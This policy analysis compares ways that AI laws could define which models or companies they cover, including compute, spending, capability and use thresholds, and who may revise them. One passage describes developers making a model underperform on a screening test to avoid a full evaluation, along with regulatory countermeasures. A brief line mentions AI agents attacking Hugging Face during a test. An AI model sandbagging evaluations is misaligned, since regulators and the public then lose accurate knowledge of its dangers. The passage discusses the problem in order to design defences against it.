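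Outside checks matter because a company may decide that the law doesn't apply to it. The group cites an earlier AI policy in New York that left this decision to the companies, and warns that such a policy can fail because hardly any companies comply.

The group concluded that lawmakers should not use compute alone. Besides the familiar problems of better algorithms, distillation and computation in everyday use, it noted that text, image and video models need very different amounts of compute, and that the total doesn't show how a developer releases a model or who uses it. If lawmakers use compute at all, the group thinks it works best as a first filter, as do Heim and Koessler. The group still preferred compute to other measures of cost, such as dataset size, which are harder to compare between developers.

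### Tests based on the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large AI companies instead of particular models. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development for broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration, and a law could instead count only spending on compute.

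Suppose Larkspur, the invented chatbot company, spends $700 million on such research in 2027 and budgets $1.2 billion for 2028. The clause covers it from the start of 2028, whatever the size of its models. Because planned spending counts, coverage doesn't lag by a year as it does under California's revenue test.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that much of the danger does not come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might also run hundreds of small models together, none of them above a compute threshold.

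A company-based law also doesn't need to define when a modified model counts as a new one. A covered company could report at regular intervals on dangerous abilities in anything it was training, storing or running. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such a law to need fewer updates, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models.

The California working group was more sceptical. It pointed out that small organisations can build influential models, as DeepSeek did, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by conventional measures such as head count. A general test of size could also cover a huge company in another industry that was only trying out AI. A test of AI spending largely avoids this problem, but it could still miss a small developer that works very efficiently.

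Companies might also split their spending between subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat related companies as one in areas such as banking and labour law, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. Honest accounting could be a harder problem, because two careful companies might report quite different research budgets if the same chips serve customers by day and run experiments by night.

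According to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), a proposed California ballot measure would create a state commission to regulate "frontier AI companies", defined partly by their scale and by whether they do substantial AI research and development in the state.

Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they do not have a very good answer for dangerous AI systems built by companies behind the frontier. If many such companies could build models that help with biological weapons, a law aimed at five or ten large firms would not be enough.

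### Tests based on what a model can do

A capability test comes closest to what lawmakers are worried about, but they have to specify which capability and how to measure it. An early draft of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any equally good models trained with less. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, critics found the "equally good" criterion too vague because the draft did not name the benchmarks for comparing models.

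Naming a benchmark in a statute creates a different problem, because most benchmarks become too easy within years or even months, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out. The paper proposes a statistical method that places many benchmarks and models on a single scale, so that researchers can compare models that haven't been tested on the same benchmarks. A statute could refer to a scale like this and keep working as individual benchmarks became too easy.

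The scores would still be uncertain. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of about 154 on its capabilities index, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. If the law covered models scoring above 155, Google could cite the central estimate to argue that the model was exempt, while a regulator could cite the top of the range to argue that it was covered.

A fixed score also goes out of date quickly. Suppose a legislature had set the threshold at 140 in early 2025, just above GPT-4.5's score of 137. By July it would have covered Alibaba's open Qwen3 reasoning model, which scores 145. Without an update, officials would soon have had to examine many models well behind the best.

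A general score is also a poor measure of any particular danger. A law could instead use evaluations for specific risks, such as tests of whether a model helps beginners make a toxic agent. The working group found this approach promising but thought it unclear which evaluations were trustworthy enough. It suggested learning from the tests run by the US and UK government institutes, and from the capability thresholds in companies' safety frameworks.

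At one stage, committee amendments to California's SB 53 would have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded their own capability thresholds and what they did about it, according to an earlier State Assembly analysis. These disclosures could have given lawmakers more to compare when choosing a common threshold.

### Who tests a model before anyone has to?

If the duty to evaluate a model applies only when the model has a dangerous capability, someone must evaluate it first to find out whether the duty applies. A developer that doesn't look for the capability will have no result that triggers the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such a trigger would give developers a perverse incentive not to investigate or disclose dangerous properties, when the public depends on them for most of what it knows about these risks.

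Timing makes this worse because dangerous properties may emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. A developer could sincerely say that it did not yet know whether the law covered its model. Ball and Ramakrishnan would still consider a capability trigger for models that clearly show highly dangerous abilities. It could work as a backstop, for example after an incident or a discovery by outside researchers, but someone would first have to find the danger by other means.

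A law can avoid this circularity by using a different trigger for the first test. It could require every developer that spends more than a set amount on AI to run a short standard test on each new model, and require a full evaluation only for models that do well on it.

Suppose large developers produce 100 new models a year and five of them are dangerous. The short test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones. On average, it flags 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 harmless ones a year, so evaluators examine 14 models in depth instead of 100 and miss one dangerous model every two years.

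Such a test would have to be cheap and hard to manipulate. A company trying to avoid a full evaluation could train its model to do badly, or test it without the tools that make it more capable. The regulator could discourage this by choosing some of the questions itself, keeping them secret until the test, and occasionally retesting models that had passed as harmless. It could also set the passing score cautiously, because an unnecessary evaluation usually does less harm than a missed danger.

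This still leaves out small developers. Extending the short test to every company that fine-tunes a model would cover thousands of harmless companies. Smaller developers could instead have to take the test only above a compute threshold well below the EU's, perhaps 10^24 FLOP. Compute would then be the first filter the working group had in mind, but it would trigger a much lighter duty than a full evaluation.

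### Tests based on use

A law could cover any model with more than, say, ten million monthly users. A mistake in such a model could affect many people, and the company behind a popular chatbot can count its users fairly easily. Users are much harder to count when other businesses build the model into their own products, and the developer of a freely downloadable model may not know how many people use it. The working group therefore suggests that governments might need other ways to monitor the market.

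User numbers are a poor guide to the risk of catastrophic misuse, since a biological model with 300 users could be more dangerous than a homework assistant with 30 million. A trigger based on user numbers would also come too late to protect anyone from a model during internal testing. AI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, for example.

Lawmakers can also regulate the kind of use instead of its scale, as Korea does for hiring and loans. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required businesses to assess AI systems whose decisions could affect people's access to jobs, insurance and other services. They argue that just posting a job ad on social media might have counted, because an algorithm determines who sees it.

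The bill would therefore have required paperwork for many harmless uses and put duties on businesses that usually cannot tell whether a model learned to deceive people during training. Such rules can make sense for a loan decision, where the harm depends on the use, but they are badly suited to finding the most dangerous models.

### Combining two tests

As the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes, most of SB 53's requirements already depend on both compute and revenue. Compared with a single test, a law covers fewer companies if they must meet both tests and more if meeting either is enough. The table applies four rules to four invented developers in 2027.

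| Developer | 10^26 FLOP and $500m in revenue | $1bn of AI research | 10^25 FLOP and $1bn of AI research | 10^25 FLOP or $1bn of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkspur: $620m in revenue, $700m of research, model at 1.02 × 10^26 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Start-up: no revenue, $3bn of research, model at 6 × 10^25 | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Small laboratory: $60m of research, model at 2 × 10^25 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
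| Small laboratory: $60m of research, distilled model at 5 × 10^24 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

A compute threshold of 10^25 combined with a spending test would cover more frontier models than SB 53 does without burdening start-ups that spend little. But lawmakers would have to choose the spending threshold carefully, because setting it at $1 billion would exclude Larkspur, which California already regulates.

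No rule in the table covers the distilled model. A state could reach it only by testing the model's abilities or designating it individually.

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe another combination, in which training a single model above 10^26 FLOP brings all of a company's risky activities under the law. This would help with the problem that Anthropic disclosed in December 2026, because if any one of its models crossed that threshold, the law could require the company to assess the smaller Claude models too. The combination would not help with a company that reached the frontier without crossing the threshold.

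### Who can change the threshold?

Any measure a law uses will probably need revision. The working group wanted officials to be able to replace the measure as well as change the threshold. Existing laws and proposals give this power to very different bodies.

| Law or proposal | Who makes the change | What they can change | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The compute threshold, up or down; additional benchmarks and indicators | Threshold still 10^25; power apparently unused |
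| SB 53 | California's legislature, after yearly advice | Anything | First advice due by January 1, 2027 |
| Early SB 53 | California's attorney general | The definition of a large developer | Removed before the bill passed |
| SB 1047 | A state agency, with a board's approval | The compute thresholds | Vetoed |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | The government, by presidential decree | The compute threshold | Still 10^26, with no reported change |
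| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce | The compute threshold, upwards only | Pending |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | The definition of a covered system, every year | Pending |

Under Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act, the Commission changes the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that the main law authorises it to adopt. The Commission consults experts from the member states and sends the finished text to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Either can block it within three months, or six if one of them asks for more time, but neither can amend it. They can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts.

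The Commission may use this power to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, for instance when algorithms improve. Raising the threshold only because the AI Office was short of staff would be harder to justify. The Commission can also add benchmarks and, under Article 52(4), update the criteria for designating individual models.

The Commission can change figures faster when they appear only in its guidelines, such as the 10^23 test for general-purpose models, because neither Parliament nor the Council can block the change.

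In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires it to advise each year on how to keep the definition of a frontier model aimed at "the frontier of artificial intelligence development". That goal does not mention compute, so the department could recommend a different measure. It must also align its advice with any definition in federal law, as far as this is consistent with SB 53's purposes. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, that requirement would favour keeping the 10^26 threshold.

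The California Department of Technology said its first review would consider only public comments that arrived before June 1, 2026. Anthropic disclosed information about its training compute six months later, but the department can still take it into account because SB 53 separately requires it to assess recent evidence. The department had not filed its report, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, by August 2026, according to the state's register of reports, and it appears not to have done so by early December.

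*SB 1047* would have given officials more formal power. California's Government Operations Agency would have updated the definition of a covered model by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models. If the agency adopted no regulation, the original definition would have stayed in force, according to the text in AGORA.

The agency could have changed the compute threshold, but the statute fixed the minimum cost at $100 million, rising with inflation. On Clark's 2024 estimate, a run of 10^25 operations cost about $10 million. Lowering the compute threshold to that level would therefore have made almost no difference, because the cost test would still have excluded the models that the lower threshold added. The agency's power would have served mainly to raise the threshold, much as the FRONTIER Act's expressly does.

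### Speed and certainty

There are two common but opposite worries about a fixed compute threshold. Orrick's law firm note *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents California's yearly review as a response to the risk that more and more companies will cross the threshold. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the threshold will miss powerful models as training becomes more efficient. Both can happen at once, so a power to raise the threshold but not lower it would address only the first risk.

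California's procedure is slow for either purpose. If the legislature accepts the department's first advice and passes an ordinary law in 2027, the new definition will normally take effect in January 2028, 19 months after the deadline for public comments. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every 16 months, a rate the Reason Foundation cites, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of about 2.3 over those 19 months. If efficiency doubled every nine months, as other research suggests, the compute needed would fall by a factor of more than four.

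An agency could change the threshold within months, but companies need to know the rules before they start an expensive training run. Suppose a company begins a run of 6 × 10^25 operations in March, when the threshold is 10^26, and the agency lowers the threshold to 5 × 10^25 in May. The company now has duties it has no staff or budget for. The agency could avoid this by announcing changes six months ahead and applying them only to runs that begin afterwards, with an exception for urgent dangers.

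Regulation is least predictable when officials don't publish a test. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Unpublished criteria let officials respond quickly, but developers cannot plan for them, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat rival companies alike.

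### Accountability and industry influence

There is a good argument for leaving the definition to elected lawmakers, since it determines which companies must obey the law. The EU's procedure is a reasonable compromise because the Commission does the technical work and elected politicians can block a change. The change takes effect if they do nothing, whereas in California a recommendation lapses unless legislators act on it.

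Legislatures are open to industry pressure too. Lawmakers replaced the attorney general's power with yearly advice "to address opposition concerns", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). A company that likes the present threshold now only has to block bills that would change it, and it can try to do so every year.

An agency might be easier to influence in other ways, because it depends on a small pool of experts. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, notes that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California working group, now works at Anthropic, and that Ball now works at OpenAI. Both worked on the report before these moves, and there is no sign that their work was biased. But an agency that set thresholds would need clear rules about such moves, since a small change in a threshold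 could free an expert's future employer from its duties.

The Trump administration has also been considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, according to Lawfare. All frontier developers would have to follow its rules, and could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics fear that the industry would capture the organisation or that its rules would stifle companies. Lawfare argues that designing its governance and supervision carefully can reduce both risks. It would be sensible not to let the organisation define "frontier developer", because its members could exempt themselves or impose costs on smaller rivals.

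### A threshold that follows the frontier

A law could avoid some of these disputes with a threshold that moves automatically, such as one that covers every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest model so far. This would keep the regulator's workload fairly steady. Kumar and Manning forecast that such a rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, while the number above a fixed threshold would grow faster every year.

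But each developer's duties would depend on how much compute its competitors used. If the largest run to date used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 and would cover Larkspur's model at 1.02 × 10^26. If a rival then used 2 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26. Larkspur could then release a more powerful model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and have no duties for it.

Developers usually keep their compute totals secret, so no developer could calculate the threshold alone. A regulator could collect the figures confidentially and publish one threshold each January for the year ahead. The regulator would need a lower, fixed threshold for the reporting duty, or it might never learn about the largest run.

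The same idea works with capability scores, and would handle efficiently trained models better. If the best model scored 154 on Epoch AI's index and a law covered every model within ten points of that, it would include Alibaba's Qwen3, at 145, even though Qwen3 is probably below the EU's compute threshold. A developer would know whether its model was covered only after testing it, so the law would still need another trigger to require the test.

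Under a moving threshold of either kind, a model can drop out of the class without becoming any safer, a weakness that Hacker and colleagues identified in the EU's relative standard. The law would therefore also need a fixed test for the most dangerous abilities, such as guiding a beginner through making a biological weapon, and a rule that keeps models with those abilities covered until society has better defences.
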